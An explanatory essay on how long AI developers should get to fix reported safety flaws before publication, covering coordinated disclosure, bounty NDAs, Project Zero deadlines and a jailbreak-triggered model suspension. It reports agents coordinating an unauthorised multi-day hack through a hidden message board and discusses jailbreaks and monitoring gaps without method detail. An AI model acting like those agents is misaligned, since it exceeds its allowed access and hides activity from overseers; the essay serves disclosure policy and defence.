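# Remediation windows before AI safety findings are published

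## What a remediation window is and which findings it applies to

A remediation window is the time an AI developer has to fix a safety gap after an outside assessor reports it and before the assessor makes it public. The developer is the company that trains and runs the model. The assessor may be a university group, a nonprofit, a government institute or an individual. The reported gap, called a finding, may be in a model, a product, a safeguard or the company's own practices. The two sides may also agree on an embargo, which is a promise to keep the finding private until some date or event.

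Suppose an assessor finds an input that makes a public chatbot explain how to build a chemical weapon. An input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse is called a jailbreak. She tells the developer, who asks for six weeks to fix it before she publishes. If she agrees, anyone else who finds the jailbreak in the meantime can use it, and the public won't know about the risk. If she publishes that afternoon, many people will learn a jailbreak they would never have found themselves. Someone has to decide whether to give the developer six weeks, and whether that can be extended to twelve.

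People in software security have argued over this decision for decades, and many proposals for AI start from the compromise they reached, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw first tells the party that can fix it, then tells the public later, on an agreed or announced schedule. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such disclosures since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the aim is to reduce attackers' advantage while the people responsible work on the flaw, since a public warning may help attackers more than users if users can't act on it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes the usual custom as a fixed period, often 90 days. Chinese regulations have, since 2021, forbidden researchers to publish details before a fix exists. CERT/CC's staff don't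 claim to have a formula for getting the timing right, and they call disclosure a "wicked problem", one with incomplete and changing requirements.

### From discovery to full detail

A finding that goes through the whole process passes seven stages.

1. Discovery. The assessor notices the weakness, in a planned test or by luck, and records enough to show it again.
2. Private report. The assessor tells the developer, and the window opens. This takes a channel, and many companies lack one: of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), only 64% had a way to receive reports. A channel may also lead nowhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, recount that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address evidence of a jailbreak that had produced chemical-weapon instructions. He got an automated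 reply and nothing else.
3. Confirmation. The developer's staff reproduce the weakness and decide how urgent it is. They need to know the model, the version and the product through which the assessor reached it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.
4. Fix. Engineers change the model or the safeguards around it.
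5. Retest. Somebody checks that the fix works, ideally the person who found the weakness. CERT/CC treats this as part of the fix. With AI it deserves a stage of its own, because a model that passes once may fail on the tenth try.
6. Publication. The assessor tells the public what the weakness was and what people can do about it.
7. Release of full technical detail. The method itself comes out, some time after publication or never.

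The CERT/CC version of this sequence instead ends with deployment, when the fix reaches the systems that need it. Deployment comes after publication because users often have to install a patch themselves, so they need to know it exists. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, so it may deploy the fix before publication. Customers then don't need the publication to get the fix. But it can still alert agent developers (who build products in which a model acts through tools such as browsers or email) and deployers (organisations that use those products in their own work), who may have months of past activity to check for damage.

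### Three delays with different reasons

Three separate things can delay publication after the private report. They are easy to confuse because they often happen in the same weeks and through the same emails. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well leading models resist jailbreaks, sent the companies an unredacted copy before its public release so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. Those two purposes would justify different waits.

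Factual review is the period in which the company may correct errors in a draft but not its conclusions. Its purpose is accuracy, which readers and the company both want. It should last as long as staff need to read the draft and look things up, so its length depends on the size of the report, not on how dangerous the finding is. A short note might need a few days. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which the nonprofit METR assessed risks at four large developers, would need longer because it runs to over 300 pages, according to METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy.

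Redaction is the removal of confidential or dangerous detail before publication. The justification is that some true information should stay private, such as trade secrets or the workings of a security system. The delay lasts until the two sides agree on what to cut. Unlike the other two delays, redaction can withhold information permanently, so it matters whether readers can tell what was removed. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions from METR's evaluation of GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. This assurance comes from METR itself, but the list gives outsiders something specific to question.

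A right to redact can also become a right to approve. Earlier arrangements required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. METR says its agreements for the *Frontier Risk Report* gave the companies no such right over the public version, and calls this a meaningful improvement.

The remediation window, in the strict sense, is the time allowed for a fix. It protects people whom an attacker could harm if the finding were published before the repair, and its length depends on how long the engineering takes. A report can clear the other two delays and still wait for a fix, or it can be published with no fix expected soon. In August 2026 two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief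 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Redwood Research explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's planned remediation steps from the investigation. The investigators therefore dealt with redaction but published without judging whether any repair would work.

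When a developer asks for more time, the assessor should therefore ask what it is for. An unfinished repair doesn't justify spending another month on factual corrections. If engineers fixed a flaw weeks ago, a dispute over trade secrets is no reason to keep users from learning about it.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Coordinated disclosure grew up around bugs in code, and AI flaws fit it imperfectly.

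A model's behaviour is probabilistic. A classic software bug gives an attacker a way in, and a competent engineer can verify it. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning models have no distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, one junk email that slips through is hardly worth reporting, and even thousands might call for little more than an update to the training data, but an easy and repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. For this reason, Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports to state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

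This leaves confirmation open to dispute, which is seldom the case with code. Cattell and colleagues worry that a vendor could reject a valid report by using statistics that outsiders cannot check to claim that the system is operating within its normal parameters. They also note that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce the problem after it is repaired. An assessor who waits quietly for the fix may therefore lose her evidence unless she kept good records.

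Repairs may also be partial. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes the flaw less harmful but leaves it in place. Input filtering is one of the paper's examples of mitigation, so a filter that catches a known jailbreak would leave the underlying weakness in place. Addressing the weakness itself may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A window that closes "when the developer fixes it" therefore needs a definition of "fixed", such as a failure rate below some threshold, or it may never close.

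How serious this problem is depends on how hard it is to fix AI systems, and people disagree about that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Google's stated view that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If that is right, a window of ordinary length will often end with the weakness still there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, in which case developers have little excuse for a long window. Measured repair times are better evidence on this question than either side's general impressions.

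The same flaw can also appear in several companies' models. Spring and colleagues explain how with an older example from cryptography: every protocol that uses a weak algorithm inherits the weakness, and so does every product that uses the protocol. CERT/CC encountered the same problem in machine learning when it published a note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can trick any such classifier into giving wrong answers. CERT/CC's staff asked whom they should notify. Another paper by the inventors of gradient descent would not fix the flaw, and there was no list of everyone whose products relied on the method.

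Modern jailbreaks pose a smaller version of the problem, since they affect a handful of large developers who are easy to name. One developer's window can still end while another's model is vulnerable to the same attack, or before the other developer has heard of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, records in *FMF Information Sharing* that its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The assessor may not be free to do so either. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes leave it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company. Longpre and Appel propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive reports, pass them to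 everyone affected and coordinate publication.

"Flaw" covers more than security. The programme that catalogues software vulnerabilities defines them by harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A recruitment model that marks down older applicants may harm none of those. Cattell and colleagues would still call it a flaw, because they define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre and colleagues also use a broad definition, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. Both definitions are about systems, so neither obviously covers a company's failure to run a test it had promised, though assessors report that kind of thing too. Rules for software bugs can't simply be applied to such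 a varied category.

### Four kinds of finding

The main argument for a remediation window is that publication would help an attacker, so it is natural to sort findings by how much publishing them would help one. Near the start of their reporting form, Longpre and colleagues similarly ask whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

A remediation window should clearly cover any technique that outsiders could use against a released product, such as a jailbreak that gets weapons instructions out of a public chatbot. The case for a window is strongest here because a reader with an account can copy the method the same day. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more disclosure than developers now allow, hold that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post before the flaw is fixed. But it is mainly the method that needs to stay secret. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives overall results but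 leaves out the operational details, and the full version was offered on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. Secrecy also protects a product for less time when the technique is easy to rediscover. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

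Unwanted model behaviour is different because it may occur without an attacker. In METR's case, the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated a hack lasting several days through a message board that nobody had authorised. Publishing that agents do this gives criminals little to copy, but it gives deployers a reason to adopt a compensating control. This is a measure that lowers the risk until the flaw is fixed, such as limiting what an agent may do without permission. Cattell and colleagues similarly argue that people in a group affected by bias need to know about it so that they can change how they use the system, though the vendor also deserves a chance to fix it. If an outsider can trigger the behaviour on purpose, however, instructions for doing so are an attack technique, and the assessor should handle them as one.

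A weakness in the developer's internal safeguards might be a gap in monitoring that lets the company's own AI agents act unseen. Assessors now look for such gaps. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 exercise that tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the general question of whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. Employees and intruders already inside the network could exploit such a gap, and the agents themselves might if they came across a description of it, but most outsiders can't reach the system. The case for a window is therefore weaker than for a flaw that anyone with a chatbot account could exploit, although an exact description of an unfixed gap probably deserves more protection than a general description of a model's bad habits.

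That leaves shortcomings in company practice, such as releasing a model without the safety test that the company had promised to run first. An attacker can do almost nothing with such a finding. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index, and gave Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D-, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A low grade may tell criminals which company's products to try first, but trying a chatbot takes little effort anyway. The company can run a missing test just as well after publication as before. It can fairly ask for factual review, in case the test did take place and the assessor missed it.

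One investigation may well turn up a working jailbreak and a missed test in the same week. The assessor can report the missed test as soon as the company has checked the facts, but withholds the jailbreak until it is fixed.

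## Waiting for the fix or publishing at once, and the case for each

Some people who test AI systems withhold a jailbreak until the developer fixes it, while others publish it the day they find it. There is a serious argument for each practice. The developer usually decides when the fix is done, so an assessor who waits for it is waiting for the developer's permission to publish, which may have no set date. An assessor who rejects that arrangement can publish at once, in which case the developer learns of the flaw when everyone else does.

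### The case for waiting

Only the developer can patch a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, so publishing a jailbreak before the fix helps attackers and gives the developer no information that a private report wouldn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Although they harshly criticize the present confidentiality terms, Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) help to keep methods from attackers until a fix is ready.

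An early report may also be wrong, or right about something that doesn't matter. A model that answers a forbidden question about a pathogen has broken its rules, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answer would help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays outsiders for jailbreaks on a scale that depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers were. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers bugs the company finds in other people's software, requires a security engineer other than the finder to review each report before it goes out. An assessor who publishes on the first day has skipped this sort of check, and if she is mistaken, the company has to deal with a false alarm in public.

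Another argument for waiting is that it makes companies more willing to give outside researchers access. Anthropic gives accepted bounty participants free use of a model set up like its most advanced public one, along with a list of harmful biological questions to try to get it to answer. Sometimes it also lets them attack unreleased classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. If a company couldn't count on participants to stay silent while it was vulnerable, the argument goes, it would invite fewer of them and fewer flaws would be found. The argument is stronger for embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer and see its internal systems.

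This last argument is hard to check, since outsiders can't see which invitations a company would have withdrawn. It also supports less secrecy than companies ask for. It applies to material the company lent the tester, such as a list of dangerous questions or an unreleased classifier, but not to a jailbreak the tester found in the public product, which in principle anyone with an account could find too.

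### What bounty participants sign

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for universal jailbreaks that extract help with biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful questions.

OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5.5 bio bounty programme on 23 April 2026. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions in a clean chat without triggering moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under an NDA. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the scheme would become an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models. It doubled the reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA.

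Anthropic pays participants in its programme up to $35,000. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak outside it, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. They also may not reveal the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish whatever they submit.

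The words about resolved jailbreaks are the hardest to defend with the arguments above, because once a fix works, publication no longer gives attackers a working method for that product. A small variation might still get past the new filter, and the original might still work on a competitor's model. Those are reasons to keep the prompt itself private, but not to stop a researcher from saying that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take a similar position. They would let NDAs cover the harmful outputs and the full prompts, but leave researchers free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or once a reasonable period has passed.

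Anthropic takes a softer line on ordinary security bugs. In the May 2026 rules of its general bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Researchers must still stay silent until they have written confirmation from the company, and the rules set no deadline for it.

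### How OpenAI treats other companies

OpenAI's policy on other people's software is worth a closer look, because here OpenAI is the party that found the flaw and wants to be able to talk about it. Its starting point is the same as in the bounties. OpenAI reports privately, normally publishes only with the explicit consent of the vendor or the open-source maintainer, and doesn't commit itself to strict timelines. But it also lists circumstances in which it may publish without consent:

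- there is credible evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw;
- the vendor can't be reached or doesn't respond, so that notice may be futile;
- the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action, or has not been diligent since it received the report;
- publication is essential to protect the rights, safety, security or property of OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
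- the law requires it.

OpenAI may also publish when it and the vendor disagree materially about how serious the flaw is or how to patch it. Instead of publishing in full, it may report the flaw to a coordinating body or a government agency without the vendor's agreement. It generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties.

This version of "wait for consent" is much easier to defend than the bounty terms, because a vendor can't prevent publication by ignoring the email. Its weakness is that OpenAI alone judges whether an exception applies and reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether, so a vendor that is slow for good reasons can't be sure how long it has.

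A participant in OpenAI's own biological bounty has no comparable option. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both companies' bounties forbid outside disclosure without express consent. Some of the difference is reasonable, because customers can at least uninstall software that a vendor won't fix, whereas publishing a method for extracting weapons advice protects nobody. But OpenAI's exceptions include quiet disclosure to a public agency, which would suit a biological jailbreak well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a clause that would allow this, letting researchers notify governments and any other developer whose models have the same weakness.

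Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline, counted in days, for other people to fix the bugs that the company's models find, but researchers in Anthropic's biological bounty can't hold the company to any deadline.

### Consent without an end date

The main objection to waiting for a developer's consent is that the developer can bury a finding by never consenting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave made this objection in August 2026. They point out that the developer currently grades the severity of the report, decides when to fix the flaw and controls whether the researcher may speak. It has reasons to be slow or dismissive at each step, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Good connections don't solve the problem. Gleave's FAR.AI tests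 models for several leading developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper report that these companies listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables and never guarantee that they will act.

They contrast NDAs that never expire with the older custom in software security, where a researcher accepted an embargo of a few months and could meanwhile tell other affected parties in private. Under such NDAs, outsiders can't count the serious jailbreaks researchers have found or tell whether a company fixes them in a week or a year.

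Their example of silence is Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, which drew only an automated reply. He had used the channel that xAI's bounty rules prescribe for model problems. The jailbreak was universal, and his screenshots showed several severe responses, with the weapons instructions redacted. Under a strict consent rule, he would have had to keep quiet until somebody at xAI replied. Instead, ten months later, he disclosed that the jailbreak had existed, without describing how it worked. This is his account, and an unanswered email doesn't prove that nobody at xAI read it or changed the model. But part of his complaint is that a reporter who gets no answer can't tell whether the danger has passed.

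Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow that disorganisation or a small safety team might explain why a company ignores such an email, but they also suggest fear of liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because a written record could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A company that acknowledges a jailbreak has shown that it knew about it. As evidence that developers worry about such claims, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

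The testimony shows that at least one developer cares about liability, but not that liability explains xAI's silence or anyone else's. Liability may even give companies a reason to reply, because the researcher keeps a copy of what he sent, and a court might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that answered and started work on the problem. Still, it's easy to imagine a lawyer advising a company not to reply, and under a consent rule the company would lose little by following that advice.

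They write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions. That needs qualifying, because in its general bounty rules from May, Anthropic invites anyone who finds a jailbreak to email it to a dedicated address, with enough detail to reproduce it. This gives outside researchers somewhere to send a report, but the rules include little about what happens next, so it may be no better than the address at xAI.

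A consent rule can also backfire if it drives people to publish. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI launched the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that signing would silence participants and leave them no recourse if the company rejected their submission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter, who works in the field and thought the NDA was "a lot to ask". People who refuse to sign still have their jailbreaks, and many post them on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't want that either, and propose a limited embargo, which a clearinghouse would eventually run.

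### The case for publishing at once

The best argument for immediate publication is that some people can protect themselves if they know about a flaw. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to sort its email, and a researcher discovers that outsiders can get the agent to forward private files. The hospital could switch off forwarding the same afternoon. If the researcher waits three months for the developer to fix the flaw, the hospital bears the risk all that time without having chosen to. The argument fails when the people at risk can't act on the warning, as with a jailbreak that yields weapons advice. Most of the people an attack would hurt aren't customers, and knowing about the flaw wouldn't make them safer.

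Regulators and customers need information for a different purpose, which is to judge the company. If researchers may publish only flaws that developers have already repaired, a company with twenty open problems and no repairs will look better than one that found and fixed five. Someone choosing a supplier, or deciding whether a release was responsible, would want to know about the twenty. They don't need the prompts that expose the flaws, though, so this argument supports announcing quickly that a flaw exists but gives little support to publishing the method.

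Silence also benefits the company commercially, because it can keep selling the product while the flaw stays secret. The only pressure to fix the flaw then comes from the company's own sense of responsibility and the risk of an attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave list forcing a rapid fix among the motives of researchers who publish without permission.

This summer Anthropic drafted a scale that rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The level depends on a jailbreak's total score on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. On the last criterion, a method that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic proposes to calibrate its response to the level.

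The same jailbreak could therefore rank higher, and get faster attention, if its finder posted it than if she reported it privately. The higher ranking is reasonable because a public method is more dangerous, and Anthropic can raise a level at its discretion. But an impatient researcher may conclude that she should publish at once. Someone who favours waiting can cite the same scale, since it treats an unfixed jailbreak as worse once it is public.

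Anthropic also endorses the security community's long-held view that finding vulnerabilities and responsibly disclosing them does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. This view concerns software bugs, which defenders can patch, and "responsibly" usually implies private notice first. It therefore supports publishing eventually, but not necessarily on the first day.

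Some researchers have routinely published their findings at once. Spring and colleagues observed in 2020 that people in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, worked under a "zero notification paradigm", posting results without first warning those who built or used the algorithms. The practice was easier to defend because many of the results concerned general algorithms with no vendor to warn, and the most popular attack models, which researchers had chosen for their manageable mathematics, bore little resemblance to what a real intruder would do. Spring and colleagues nevertheless thought it almost certain that the practice would conflict with the customs of software security once such a paper described a vulnerability in a widely used product, though they declined to predict which side would give way.

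The old excuse for not giving notice has mostly gone, because there are only a few large developers to notify about a modern jailbreak. Some testers now notify them, as the *AI Security Leaderboard* did. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe publication on X as a common choice among jailbreakers in 2026. They give no count, and people who post on X are not necessarily the academics whom Spring and colleagues had in mind. The habit of publishing without notice survives among individuals, but it is less clear how common it remains in research papers.

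### Company ratings

Publishing without a remediation window is, or should be, uncontroversial when a report covers an AI company's practices, such as whether it has a whistleblowing policy or lets outsiders test its models before release. Most findings from organisations that rate AI companies are of this kind. They are of little use to attackers, so the company can fairly expect only a right of reply, meaning a chance to supply evidence and correct mistakes.

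For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine companies on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, just over six weeks later. Five companies answered. A panel of seven experts received the answers on 3 June, along with a much larger body of public material, and the index came out in July. The method has four steps (choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence and grading), and company review of the draft grades is not one of them.

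That means a reviewer who misreads the evidence won't hear about it until after publication. This matters more than usual because the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish a company that behaves badly from one that discloses badly. A few days of factual review would help and would delay the index very little.

Unlike the bounties, this arrangement encourages companies to respond, because it gives them a right of reply rather than a right of consent, which would give them a reason not to answer. When xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, the institute graded it anyway, and it fell from fourth place to seventh with an F overall. When xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper, it faced no consequences for ten months. Any working jailbreak included as evidence in a rating would need separate treatment.

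### The Claude Fable 5 case

Both sides can cite the events of June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5, which the company considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, went only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with much heavier safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic later said their method got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* relays accounts that Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also talked to US officials.

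On Friday 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The longer text in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) adds that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. ITPro quotes Anthropic's warning that applying such a standard to everyone would stop nearly all new model releases.

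The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without signing an NDA, nobody gets paid, researchers may warn other affected developers, and they may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

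Those who favour waiting see the case as a warning about acting on an unchecked report. When Anthropic tested the finding, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. It concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its safeguards had been blocking as a precaution. If that is right, a model that Anthropic described as serving hundreds of millions of people was unavailable for more than two weeks because of a minor finding, and a fortnight of checking beforehand might have prevented this.

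Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but there is some outside support for it. Moussouris read the report and told Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* that she thought the model was "working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, though Anthropic had shown her the report. We would need the government's technical reasons to settle the matter, and its letter to the company didn't contain them.

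In the accounts above, the finding passed privately from Amazon to Anthropic and on to the government, and the damage came from an official order, not from premature publication. An embargo on publication would therefore not have prevented it. An embargo strict enough to do so would have barred Amazon from speaking to its own government, which is the kind of restriction that critics of the bounty NDAs find least acceptable.

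People who favour early publication can point to the customers, who lost a product overnight and had to rely mostly on the company whose safeguards were in question to learn why. On the first day, Anthropic mentioned a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Its fuller account of 30 June included the exploit code. The two accounts are compatible, but a customer deciding in mid-June whether Fable 5 was safe to build on would have wanted the fuller one sooner. A short public summary of the finding, without the technique, would have let other experts support or dispute what Moussouris said.

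Critics of consent rely most on what happened afterwards. Anthropic now has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for biological jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biological misuse is no less dangerous. The sequence of events fits their explanation, but the difference could also exist because a published cyber finding can help defenders repair their systems, while a published biological one mostly can't. Both explanations may be true. The pressure in this case was a government order that took a flagship product off the market, so it is weak evidence of what a researcher could achieve with a post on X. The repair was also hurried, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

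Judging by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's survey of the field, Anthropic's new channel for reporting jailbreaks is the most open that any leading developer has offered. Researchers who use it must still agree on a publication date with Anthropic, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no limit on how long that may take.

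## Fixed deadlines in software security and their use for AI

A fixed deadline limits how long a developer can delay publication. The assessor tells the developer that she will publish the finding after a stated number of days, whether or not it has repaired the flaw. The developer gets time to make the repair, and the public eventually learns of the flaw.

With the deadline, the assessor publishes if the two sides fail to agree or the developer ignores her email. A developer that wants more time therefore has to reply, explain what is holding up the repair and ask for an extension. The assessor doesn't have to decide how long to wait, and if she gives every company the same number of days, no company can easily take the deadline as a personal threat.

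All of this depends on the developer believing that she will publish. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, has spent years making its deadline believable. In an FAQ updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) counts 1,927 bugs that it had handled under a deadline since February 2015. It had published 60 of them with no patch available. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records only five exceptions in 12 years. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of processor flaws that the team kept private for 216 days.

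A vendor might also try to avoid the deadline by denying that there is a flaw. If a vendor calls a report invalid or refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero treats the flaw as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss, and publishes the report without waiting for the deadline, along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. This rule would be useful in AI, where testers complain that developers dispute the severity of their reports, because a developer that calls a flaw trivial has little ground for objecting when someone describes it publicly.

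### CERT/CC's 45 days

CERT/CC (2000) announced a 45-day deadline on a security mailing list in October 2000 and still uses it. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the 45 days start with the first report, and CERT/CC publishes the flaw when they end, even if the vendors have no patch or workaround. Any time a vendor spends arguing about whether the flaw is real therefore counts toward the 45 days.

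CERT/CC's staff think 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet and a shorter period wouldn't help. They doubt that announcing a flaw sooner serves the public unless there is evidence of an attack. But they refuse to wait indefinitely for a patch. Other people find and publish the same kinds of flaws, often with working attack code, and researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

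CERT/CC publishes after 45 days by default, but it may publish sooner if there is evidence of attacks, or later if fixing the flaw requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It may also decide not to publish at all. It warns vendors before it publishes and includes their statements, even when they disagree with its assessment. Vendors can negotiate over the date, but CERT/CC makes the final decision.

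### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's researchers adopted deadlines because they were disappointed with the results of letting vendors set the date for more than a decade. They reasoned that a bug could wait if only its finder and the vendor knew about it, but attackers were finding many of the same bugs. From 2021 until November 2026, their team, Project Zero, followed a rule it called "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero held back the technical details for another 30 days so that users could install the patch. Otherwise, Project Zero published the details on day 90.

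A vendor could get a 14-day extension if it named a release date within that period and committed to it. A vendor that expected to need longer got no extension. The team introduced this grace period because some vendors release patches once a month, and a deadline might fall two days before the next release. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 238 bugs during the grace period.

The deadline was seven days for a bug that attackers were already using, and Willis (2021) allowed a vendor three more days if it expected to fix the bug in that time. Secrecy does little good in such a case because the attackers already have the method, and their targets may not know that they need to protect themselves.

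In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would publish a notice within about a week of each report. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. For example, an entry in the team's *Reporting Transparency* shows that it reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the 90 days end on 28 January 2027. The notices are mainly for companies that build on other companies' products. A chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on, and a phone maker that sees the notice knows to ask about the fix. Willis admitted that a vendor whose products no other company builds on would get unwelcome attention for a problem that only it could solve.

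CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* gives the opposite advice. It tells reporters "Don't tease", because a skilled person who learns that a product feature has a flaw can often find the flaw. Willis thought his notices were too vague to help attackers this way. Much of the disagreement may be about how specific a notice is, since "macOS Frameworks" covers a great deal of code and naming a single feature would narrow the search far more. Project Zero has kept the notices in its current policy.

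On 13 November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced Project Zero's 90+30 rule with a single 90-day deadline. Project Zero now publishes the details of a bug on day 90, whether the vendor patched it on day 47, on day 90 or not at all. Under the old rule, it would have published them on day 77 for a patch on day 47, and on day 120 for a patch on day 90. For now, the change gives vendors that patch quickly more time before publication and those that patch late up to a month less. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

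Silvanovich's reasons all concern language models. The models help attackers find bugs faster, so a bug is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. They also help attackers work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, so withholding the details for another month gives users a false sense of security. And with these models, her own team finds several bugs a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which is too many to negotiate over. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), negotiating over whether a vendor had really fixed a bug could take several rounds of messages for one report. The team will still track repairs and tell the public about them, but repairs no longer affect the publication date.

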